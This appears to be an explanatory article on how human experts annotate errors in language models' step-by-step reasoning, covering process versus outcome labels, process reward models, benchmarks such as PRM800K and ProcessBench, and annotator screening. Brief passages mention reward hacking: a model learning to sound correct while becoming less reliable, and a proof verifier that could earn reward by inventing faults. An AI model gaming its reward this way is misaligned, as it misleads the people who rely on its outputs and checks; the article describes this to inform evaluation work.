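# Human expert annotation of errors in AI reasoning: protocols, label quality and cost

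## Why people are asked to judge a model's reasoning

A large language model given a hard problem usually writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to many pages. Human expert annotation means paying people who know the subject to read these traces and mark where they go wrong. Most of the published work concerns mathematics.

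Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, give a short example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The model's solution goes line by line:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.

One more line gives x = 14. Each line is a step, the unit an annotator judges. If the last line had read x = 7, the first five steps would still be correct, and an annotator would mark the error at step 6.

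### Outcome labels and process labels

An outcome label judges the final answer and nothing else. A process label judges the reasoning, either step by step or by the number of the earliest wrong step, in which case it is a first-error label. On most easy problems the two kinds of label agree. They part company on a solution that Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print in an appendix. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He is closed on Monday and Friday, and sells 20 crates over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so he missed it by 55. The model got there like this:

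1. Start from 120 and take away 20, 15, 12 and 18.
2. 120 − 55 = 65.
3. Sam sold only 65 crates, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55.

Step 2 adds up the sales incorrectly, getting 55 instead of 65. Step 3 then treats the remainder, which should be the shortfall, as the number of crates sold and subtracts it from 120 again. The two errors cancel only because the wrong total, 55, happens to equal the correct shortfall. A program that compares the final answer with the key passes this solution, but the annotator marked step 2 as the first error.

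Faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer does no harm to someone who only wants the number, but it misleads a pupil who copies the method or anyone who trusts the same reasoning to work out next week's sales. Uesato and colleagues separated reasoning errors from wrong answers because wrong answers are easy to filter out with an answer key, while faulty reasoning behind a right answer passes the same check. They also caution that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network, so an annotator who finds no fault has checked the argument but learned less about how the model reached its answer.

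Process labels mainly serve to train a second model to score reasoning. They can also test automatic judges, which are models that label reasoning in place of a person. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, and a judge does well if it picks the same step. A developer who claims that a model reasons reliably, as opposed to answering correctly, also needs somebody to have read the reasoning.

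### What a process reward model does with a label

A process reward model reads a solution and gives each step a probability of being correct. It is itself a language model, and it learns in much the usual way. Lightman and colleagues had theirs predict a label after the last word of every step, and training made the annotator's labels more probable. For the bread problem, with its first error at step 2, the quantity to minimise is

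−log p₁ − log(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities that steps 1 and 2 are correct. Raising p₁ and lowering p₂ both reduce it. Step 3 plays no part, because Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake; Uesato and colleagues counted every later step as incorrect too. A model that learns from outcome labels would get the opposite lesson from this solution, since the answer is right and all three steps share the credit.

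To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. Six steps at 0.98 give 0.89, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the product falls to 0.09. Multiplication also lowers the scores of long solutions, so fifty correct steps at 0.98 give only 0.36. A developer can use such scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Using them as rewards is riskier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. An annotator who accepts a plausible but wrong step can therefore do more harm than a single bad label would suggest.

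*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, rather than whether its latest step is correct. Labels for this need no annotators. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known method, Math-Shepherd. A model continues the solution from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. On the bread problem, step 2 could get credit because the continuation the model actually wrote reaches 55.

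### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on problems in ordinary language, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They trained one model to imitate complete human-written solutions, as a form of process feedback, and another only on whether its final answers were right. The two models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% for the imitating model and 23.5% for the answer-trained model. But among solutions with a right answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the answer-trained model's.

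These last two figures are uncertain. They are based on 200 solutions per model, and they fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters found it. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen solutions that had been marked as containing errors, and they disagreed with the annotator about one, which had been marked for a blank line before the answer. Some of the errors are clear, though. One solution about face masks states that "there are 2 days in a day", even though all its arithmetic is correct.

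Human step labels played a smaller part in Uesato and colleagues' study than its title suggests. Annotators' work on 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels, and a process reward model trained on these helped to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. It did better than a reward model trained only on outcome labels, but by less than one percentage point on both wrong answers (14.1% against 14.8%) and faulty traces (3.5% against 4.4%). The outcome-trained reward model agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that this agreement may not carry over to fields where bad reasoning often leads to well-rated results.

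Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. This reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, more than either an outcome-trained reward model or a majority vote among the sampled solutions. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

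The two models in that comparison also differed in their training data, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome-trained model had learned from a different set of solutions, about ten times larger, while the process-trained model had learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. To separate the effects, they used the large process reward model instead of human annotators to label solutions, then trained small models on identical solutions with different kinds of label. Process labels gave better results at every dataset size. The same curves suggest why the DeepMind result looked different. A little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and its advantage grows as step labels are added. This is probably because most attempts at a hard problem fail, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information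 compared with showing where it went wrong.

This evidence has two limitations. In the cleaner experiment, a model supplied the labels. Success was also always judged by the final answer, so the scores show an advantage in choosing right answers but don't measure whether the chosen solutions were better argued.

### How reasoning models learn now

Neither study describes current practice. According to Yang and colleagues' survey of the recipes that developers publish, the main source of progress in mathematics and code has been reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. A widely used method then scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three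 of eight solutions pass the check, each of those gets about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. The bread solution would pass, so it would get the same score as the sound ones.

When no program can check the result, developers use rubrics. In the usual form, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt comes with a list of criteria, with positive weights for what the response should do and negative weights for what it should avoid. An automatic judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the weighted verdicts combine into a reward between 0 and 1. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

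Where automatic judges are used, people still read reasoning, mostly to provide the judges' initial training data and to check how well they work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case, a model that writes proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Mathematicians first scored proofs as rigorous (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0), and a verifier was trained to predict the scores. Each score covers a whole proof, so it is coarser than step labels. The verifier could also earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the faults, so the mathematicians scored its critiques as well, and another model learned from those scores to check whether the faults were real. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. Experts then graded the finished model's best proofs, and its score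 of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition is based on their grading.

Other recent projects use expert labour in similar ways. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof verifier by rewarding it according to how well its analysis agrees with experts' findings. *ProofVerifier* (2026) has people audit labels on which several models agree, and this reduced annotation effort more than twelvefold. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human step labels as accurate but scarce, and as both the starting point and the standard for automatic methods.

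Even researchers who label reasoning steps without annotators use human judgments to show that their labels work. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each proof in prose and, step for step, in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean's result for each formal step became the label for the matching sentence. This produced about 152,000 step labels without human annotation. A verifier trained on them beat one trained on PRM800K, with the same base model and training recipe, on four of five benchmarks. One of those four came from the same pipeline as the training data, so most of the evidence that the verifier works elsewhere comes from outside tests, including a set of olympiad proofs graded by people. On ProcessBench, which has expert labels, the verifier trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher. The machine labels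 also needed checking. Another model audited a sample before the final filtering and found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs that the pipeline had marked as wrong.

### The cost of reading hard reasoning

Easy reasoning problems hardly need annotators, because checking answers against a key catches most errors. Annotators are needed more for harder problems, where right answers more often hide wrong steps, and for proofs, which have no answer key. Shao and colleagues report that manual annotation also took longer as problems got harder and errors subtler. Yang and colleagues report the same for longer reasoning, and add that near the limit of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

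Even in grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues found signs that annotators agree less about flaws when the final answer is right. On their training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong, two annotators named the same first error 92% of the time. On solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole trace was sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.915 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The tasks differ, and kappa tends to fall when one verdict is rare, so the drop overstates the change. But Uesato and colleagues also attribute the lower agreement to the flaws themselves, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains one clear error, while a flaw that leaves the answer intact takes finer judgment to identify.

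For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Although the annotators only had to find errors in existing solutions to olympiad problems, they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve a problem. Both speed and quality suffered until the organisers gave them reference solutions, which are known to be correct. Shao and colleagues are more hopeful and observe that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, though the ProcessBench annotators did so slowly and without much confidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that models now write proofs of long-standing open problems. No reference solution exists for a theorem that nobody had proved before.

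## What counts as an error, and in which step

An annotator who reports an error at step 4 needs to know where step 4 begins and ends, which is often unclear in the model's solution. By convention, a blank line separates two steps, but models use blank lines very differently. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models for ProcessBench. Some solutions had so many blank lines that individual steps contained no complete thought, while others packed several arguments into one paragraph, which makes it hard to hold annotators to one standard.

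### Cutting a solution into steps

Zheng and colleagues therefore had a model re-segment every solution before annotation. They replaced all line breaks with spaces and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines between logically complete steps without changing the words. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same in *LSR-Ben*, using Qwen3-32B on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. They checked 360 by hand and found fewer incomplete steps.

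This check can miss a changed word in the middle of a solution if the answer stays the same. Such a change hardly matters for testing automatic judges, because the labels describe the changed text, but it matters more for measuring how often the original model goes wrong. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter instruction in *AudioProcessBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings. They required each step to be an exact stretch of the original text and the joined steps to reproduce the whole trace, which a program can verify. They also asked for 5 to 12 steps in most traces, advised against steps under about 80 characters, and warned that a bullet point does not automatically start a new step.

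Steps that are too short often contain no claim. *StepWiser* (2025) shows how splitting at blank lines separates an explanation from its equation, so an annotator sees "the total is therefore" in one step and the number in the next. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* notes that reward models then penalise valid partial steps because of where the text was split, and that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought ends. Short steps also lower the error rate, because steps that only restate earlier ones add to the total. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a study of altered logic puzzles, counted every sentence as a step, and 17 to 19% of the steps were restatements. If 30 of 100 sentences are faulty and another 18 only restate something, the error rate is 30% of all sentences but 37% of those that draw a new conclusion.

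Steps can also be too long. If a paragraph contains four inferences and one is wrong, the label marks all four as wrong, and a process reward model trained on it gets no information about which one contains the error. Splitting at blank lines can also fail to divide a solution at all. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which measures a model's uncertainty from one step to the next, excluded 185 of 1,319 solutions by a Mistral model because splitting at blank lines gave fewer than two steps. The same rule excluded none of the solutions from two other models.

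Some researchers have the model divide its own solution into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to write one step per line. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to put tags around each step of an olympiad proof, then filtered out responses made of a few long, dense steps.

### Naming the kind of error

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. A step can meet one condition without the other, and most of the difficult cases below are steps that are true but do not follow, or that follow from something false.

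Annotators get a longer list. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues described four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation, faulty algebra or a misapplied formula;
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption;
- conceptual errors, in which the solution misunderstands or misapplies a concept;
- completeness errors, in which a missing condition, constraint or justification affects the solution's validity.

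The list is not exhaustive, and Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise beyond it. They did not ask annotators to name the kind of error, because they considered such categorisation intractable. For example, the third step in the bread problem from the previous section treats the number of crates left over as the number sold. This is a conceptual error if it comes from misinterpreting the number, and a logical error if it comes from an invalid inference from the step before, but annotators cannot tell from the text which it is.

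Sun and colleagues did ask for the kind. Their annotators chose between knowledge errors (false outside knowledge), factual errors (a contradiction of the problem's own information), computational errors, logical errors and "other". If the problem puts John in New York and the solution puts him in London, the error is factual. The shares vary a lot by field:

| Field | Knowledge | Factual | Computational | Logical | Other |
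|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Chemistry | 13.0% | 9.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Physics | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 44.1% | 5.6% |
| Deductive logic | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 1.0% |

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of problems. The deductive problems come from a dataset that deliberately excludes anything that needs outside knowledge, so the absence of knowledge errors there doesn't show that the models are good at avoiding them. The categories also differ from those of ProcessBench. Sun and colleagues have no category for completeness, so a missing condition has to count as a logical error or go under "other", which already holds a fifth of the errors in biology.

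There is some evidence that people locate errors more consistently than they classify them. When two annotators independently reviewed 200 of Zhao and colleagues' audio traces, they agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on their type more than 85% of the time. These traces were easy ones, since two models had already agreed on the position and type of their errors, so the gap may well be wider on harder traces.

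### Hard2Verify's rules for proofs

A proof has no answer key, so annotators must rely more on the guidelines. Under the guidelines that Pandit and colleagues published in full, a step is correct if its computations are right and its conclusions follow from the problem and from earlier correct steps. Annotators also received an official solution, with a warning that other valid approaches may exist.

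If a step cites a theorem or an earlier result, the annotator must check that all of the result's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its conclusion correctly. Suppose a proof uses the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, but the interval is open. The step is wrong even if the function does have a maximum, because the theorem doesn't apply.

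When a solution says "the second case is similar", the annotator has to confirm that the new case meets the assumptions of the old one and that the same computation works there. For example, when x is positive, xa > xb implies a > b. A solution that then calls the case of negative x similar is wrong, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The annotator must do the work that the model skipped to find this out. If the analogy holds, the step passes, even though the model did not show that work.

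Pandit and colleagues count errors carried forward as errors. In the example from their guidelines, step 1 gives 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Annotators must mark both steps incorrect, even though the addition in step 2 is right. The rule comes from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

The rule raises the count of wrong steps without changing the verdict on any solution, since a solution with one wrong step has already failed. In Hard2Verify, annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) incorrect. That figure includes steps that are wrong only because they rely on an earlier error, so it isn't the rate at which models make new mistakes. Requiring every step of a solution to be correct is a stricter measure. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions met that standard.

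### Stopping at the first error

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because they consider the correctness of the steps after it ambiguous. For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, later steps may follow every rule of algebra but still use the wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and Sun and colleagues give the same reason for their own first-error labels.

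*The Weakest Link Tells It All* makes the idea precise by labelling beginnings of solutions instead of single steps. Let eₜ be 1 if step t introduces an error and 0 if it doesn't. The label for the solution up to step t is then

yₜ = max(e₁, …, eₜ).

Once this label becomes 1, it stays 1 for all later steps, so a list of these labels contains the same information as the step number of the first error.

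Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It kept their comparison with outcome labels simple, since labels beyond that point would have given process supervision an even larger advantage in information. It also added little work, because without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway and then only has to record where it is.

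### PRM800K's three labels

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to judge usefulness as well as correctness. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A correct step that only repeats the problem is therefore neutral. A step that is hard to check is negative even if it is correct. In their instructions, Lightman and colleagues suggested a limit of about 30 seconds for checking a step and asked labellers to mark it down if they needed pencil and paper. A step justified only by "similarly" could therefore be negative in PRM800K, even if Hard2Verify's annotators would pass it after working it out themselves.

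Lightman and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what neutral means. In the main text of their paper, they say the label indicates ambiguity and suggest it for steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. The definition in their appendix seems to make a misleading step negative. Whether a step makes progress is also a matter of degree. To find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, it helps to write out the first few powers of 2, but the instructions let labellers switch from positive to neutral at some point between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, once writing out more powers only delays the observation that the last digits repeat.

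In most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. One released solution, to a problem asking for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, has sixteen steps. The first two only announce a plan, and the labeller marked them neutral. The third factorises 200,000 incorrectly and is marked negative. The next ten factorise 20! correctly and don't depend on that error, but none of them has a label.

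### One solution under three rules

A short invented example makes the differences easier to see. A customer with $100 buys 14 notebooks at $3 each and 6 pens at $2 each, using a voucher that takes $5 off the notebooks. How much change does she get? A model answers in five steps:

1. We need the change from $100 after buying the notebooks and the pens.
2. The notebooks cost 14 × 3 = $45.
3. With the voucher, they cost 45 − 5 = $40.
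4. The pens cost 6 × 2 = $12.
5. The total is $52, so the change is $48.

The slip is in step 2, where 14 × 3 should be 42. The correct change is $51.

| Step | Errors carried forward count | First error only | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | neutral |
| 2 | incorrect | first error | negative |
| 3 | incorrect | no label | no label |
| 4 | correct | no label | no label |
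| 5 | incorrect | no label | no label |

Under Hard2Verify's rule, three of the five steps are wrong. Step 4 is correct because the price of the pens doesn't depend on the notebooks. A teacher who gives credit for sound work after a slip would mark only one step wrong. Uesato and colleagues, who counted everything after the first error as incorrect, would have marked four. So the share of wrong steps can be 20%, 60% or 80%, depending on the rule, even when everyone notices the same slip in the same solution.

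*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of wrong step. A native error is a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An accumulation error is a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise. To find accumulation errors, the paper links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it. Step 3 above has step 2 as its premise, and step 5 has steps 3 and 4. Under these definitions, step 2 is a native error, steps 3 and 5 are accumulation errors, and step 4 is correct. Giving an automatic judge only each step's premises, instead of all the earlier steps, raised its accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points.

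Zhao and colleagues chose an intermediate rule for their audio traces. They count a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error as a premise to advance the argument, but not if it only restates where the reasoning stands. They would mark steps 3 and 5 wrong, as Pandit and colleagues would. If the solution also contained the line "So far the notebooks come to $45", they could accept it, but Pandit and colleagues would mark it wrong.

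The best rule depends on how the labels will be used. Someone who wants to rely on step 5 needs to know that its figure is wrong, even if the subtraction is correct. But a developer training a model to judge single inferences may prefer to call step 5 valid. All the rules agree on which step goes wrong first, which is a good reason to collect only that label when money is short, although annotators then leave the rest of the solution unread.

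### A missing case

Some errors consist of text that isn't there. Take the equation x² + x = 0 and this solution from the instructions for PRM800K:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

The solution omits x = 0. The first two lines are still true, because the second covers only the case where x is not 0. Labellers were instructed to mark the answer as bad, because it presents an incomplete solution as complete.

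Pandit and colleagues follow the same principle and distinguish two situations. If the proof as a whole omits a case, the annotator marks its last step. If the gap lies in the proof of an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states this result, together with everything that depends on it. Their example is a claim about all real numbers, split into positive and negative numbers, in which the model proves the positive case only for integers. The conclusion of the positive case is then incorrect. (The split also leaves out zero, which the guidelines do not mention.)

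In *STEPS* (2026), a training method in which a model locates the errors, the model must instead select the segment immediately before the gap. In the solution above, that would be step 2, not step 3. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions among completeness errors, but their definition does not specify which step to mark, so two careful readers could find the same omission and mark different steps as the first error.

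This also affects how well automatic judges appear to do. Pandit and colleagues gave the judges a much shorter definition than the one their annotators used. The prompts require correctness and consistency and include the rule on errors carried forward, but they don't explain where to mark a missing case. A judge that detects the omission but marks a different step from the annotators gets no credit for finding the first error. GPT-5, the strongest judge they tested, scored 85.8 for labelling every step and 69.7 for naming the first wrong one. Naming an exact step is harder anyway, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from conventions about where to mark an error.

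### A true claim without support

Hard2Verify gives no credit for a claim that the proof hasn't justified, even if the claim is true. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The annotator objected that polynomials that are equal at one point need not have the same coefficients. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case and invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result on how evenly certain sequences spread out, without specifying the estimate it needed. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model acting as judge, accepted the faulty step in both solutions.

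ProcessBench's definition is a little more lenient, because a missing justification counts only if it is necessary and affects the solution's validity. Whether a justification is necessary depends on the reader. An olympiad solution doesn't need to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, but a less familiar lemma may need a proof, and there is no sharp line between them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ask annotators to split each step into a premise and a conclusion, and they class a true but inadequate premise as "insufficient evidence". This was the most common kind of premise error in their puzzle traces, at 24 to 27% depending on the model.

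A model may score lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench partly because Hard2Verify's annotators demanded a higher standard of proof. One process reward model from the Qwen family scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues attribute such drops to harder problems and stronger solutions, which surely explain a large part of the difference.

### Two errors that cancel

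In the bread problem, the first error is at step 2 under every rule. Step 3 is harder to judge because its two claims, that Sam sold 65 crates and that he missed his target by 55, are both true. An annotator who checks these claims against the problem will find no error, but one who checks them against step 2 will.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues have a similar category, "fortuitous correctness", in which a flawed premise leads by coincidence to a right conclusion. It accounted for fewer than 6% of steps. Whether step 3 belongs in this category depends on what makes a premise flawed. The premise is true according to the problem, but the preceding step doesn't support it, and the guidelines ask annotators to consider both the problem and the preceding step.

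Faulty reasoning behind right answers is much more common when one counts whole solutions. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Some of these solutions may be sound apart from a missing justification, because completeness errors count too. The annotators did not record kinds of error, so we can't tell from the labels how many solutions depended on luck.

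### A mistake the model later corrects

Suppose the notebook solution contained one more line before the total: "Wait, 14 × 3 is 42, so the notebooks cost $37 with the voucher." The model would get the right change, $51, but the first-error label would still be 2, the same as for the solution without the correction.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose two rules for this situation. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct, and the reasoning can continue from there. The correction above and the new total would both be correct.

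Yang, He and colleagues also tested three existing process reward models on solutions that all had right answers. Some solutions contained no errors, and others contained mistakes that the model writing them had repaired. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88% of the repaired ones. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for another and from 79% to 27% for the weakest. Yang, He and colleagues take this as a weakness of the reward models, but it partly reflects a change in what "correct" means, because a model trained to report any error should reject a solution that contains one. Recording both the error and its repair avoids this conflict. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents, has annotators note where an error begins and, separately, where the agent recovers from it.

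### When the annotator is unsure

Even with detailed guidelines, a competent reader will be undecided about some steps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instruct their annotators to lean towards marking an error if the reasoning looks questionable or insufficiently justified. Their rule for final answers is also to choose "false" when in doubt. *STEPS* does the opposite, requiring the model to return an empty list rather than guess if it can't confidently identify a root cause.

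The instructions for doubtful steps can change the measured error rate a lot. Suppose an annotator is sure that 60 of 100 steps are right and 25 are wrong, but can't decide about the other 15. The error rate is 40% if the annotator has to mark doubtful steps as errors, 25% if they mark only the steps they are sure are wrong, and 29% (25 of 85) if they may skip doubtful steps.

For whole solutions the effect grows with length. If an annotator has doubts about 5% of sound steps, and these doubts are independent of one another, the chance that a sound ten-step solution contains at least one doubtful step is

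1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Annotators told to mark errors when in doubt would then fail two in five sound solutions. Under the rule on errors carried forward, one doubtful step can also cause later steps to be marked wrong. If step 2 of the notebook solution had only been unclear, marking it wrong would have meant marking steps 3 and 5 wrong as well.

A strict tie-break can still be sensible for training, where accepted errors can do harm. But when labels are used to estimate how often models reason badly, it raises the estimate by an unknown amount. It can also change how well an automatic judge appears to perform. Sun and colleagues report that general language models tend to find too many errors and process reward models too few, where "too many" means more than the annotators marked under their instructions.

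Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for ambiguous steps, so that whoever uses the reward model can later count them as positive or negative. They tried both and got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive.

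## From written rules to a working protocol

Guidelines usually change once people start to use them. Two experts can read the same definition of an error and apply it differently to a passage that the definition's writers did not anticipate. Many projects begin with a pilot because finding these disagreements on twenty solutions costs less than finding them on two thousand.

### The pilot

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied AI models' written solutions, or traces, to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They set nine questions aside for a pilot. The lead author annotated the nine traces for three of these questions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled the eighteen traces for the other six questions. They used a form to record whether the final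 answer was right, which step was the first error, how coherent the reasoning was, and what kind of error it contained.

Two of these fields were nearly useless in the pilot, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped them. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92% of their judgements, and 75% of the error types they chose fell into just two categories. When the annotators discussed their labels, they disagreed most about cases where a model tries an approach, finds it inadequate and moves on. Yeadon and colleagues decided that an abandoned approach is not an error, but a false claim made while exploring it is.

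*TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a more lenient rule, under which a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. If a solution tries conservation of energy, makes an algebra mistake and then drops the idea, it contains an error under the first rule but not under this one. In *TrajAudit*, three experts drafted criteria separately, then merged them into one guideline, which is a low-effort way to reveal such differences before labelling starts.

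Rewriting the instructions may not be enough to make annotators agree. In *FactPICO* (2024), which assesses plain-language summaries of medical evidence, evaluators agreed poorly on the first 30 documents. Clearer instructions helped, but the evaluators still disagreed about which patients and outcomes a summary described. The organisers then showed them their worst disagreements and asked them to reach a consensus. The evaluators also agreed more on 15 documents they annotated independently afterwards, so the discussion had changed how they read new material.

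### PRM800K's two phases

OpenAI made its biggest change to PRM800K after labelling had begun. In phase 1, the model generated several candidates for each step of a solution, and a labeller rated them all. If every candidate was rated negative, the labeller could write the step instead. Otherwise the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive.

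This was slow. Many candidates were almost the same, and Lightman and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Others had one negative step after another and needed constant supervision. The labels from Phase 1, about 40,000 in all, make up 5% of the dataset and are more repetitive than the later ones.

In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling stopped at the first negative step. The released records show that labellers sometimes did a little more. For the problem about 20! from the previous section, the labeller also rated four alternatives to the faulty third step, three as neutral and one as negative.

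Phase 2 had ten rounds, called generations, each using the current reward model to select convincing solutions with wrong answers. In phase 1, where labellers could steer solutions away from errors, 85% of solutions ended correctly, compared with only 13% in phase 2. Phase 2 labellers could therefore usually assume that a solution contained a mistake. The share of correct steps nevertheless rose from 59% to 74%, presumably because a convincing wrong solution has several correct steps before its first error.

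### Entrance tests and gold questions

Before phase 2, every labeller had to answer 30 gold questions, for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with these labels at least 75% of the time.

This 75% is the threshold for admitting labellers to PRM800K, though people sometimes report it as the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. The confusion may come from the earlier DeepMind study, in which Uesato and colleagues used the same number differently. They had two people annotate 20% of the training problems and dropped annotators whose agreement with others was below 75%, which removed 4 of the 21 annotators and 21% of the labelled data. When they checked the disputed cases, they found that the dropped annotators had typically been the ones in error, which the agreement rate alone could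 not have shown.

Their entrance test was also much shorter. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 passed. A short test lets in more weak candidates by luck. If each question simply counts as right or wrong, the chance of passing depends on a candidate's true accuracy as follows:

| True accuracy | At least 3 of 4 | At least 23 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
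| 60% | 48% | 4% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Good candidates pass either way, but the longer test screens out nearly all the weak ones. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates only on solutions where three authors agreed on the first major mistake. Such a test shows whether a candidate can find a clear error, but even a long one gives little evidence of how they would handle borderline cases. If the researchers' answer to a gold question is wrong, candidates who answer it correctly lose marks.

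An entrance score also loses its meaning if candidates can see the answers before they finish. *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, reports that twelve selected candidates' labels matched the reference 65% of the time at first and 92% after they had seen the reference and revised their work. *DeliChess* warns that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference, not how reliably they label on their own.

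A labeller who passes can still become careless later. In each generation of phase 2, OpenAI designated 10 to 20 more problems as gold questions and served them at random among the ordinary work. If labellers can't tell which problems are gold, they have to take equal care over all of them. The researchers removed labellers whose quality slipped too far, and they used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes. With so few questions, they could catch a collapse more easily than a slow decline. For a labeller who is right 85% of the time, the standard error on 15 questions is

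√(0.85 × 0.15 / 15) ≈ 0.09,

so a score of 75% in one generation could easily be bad luck.

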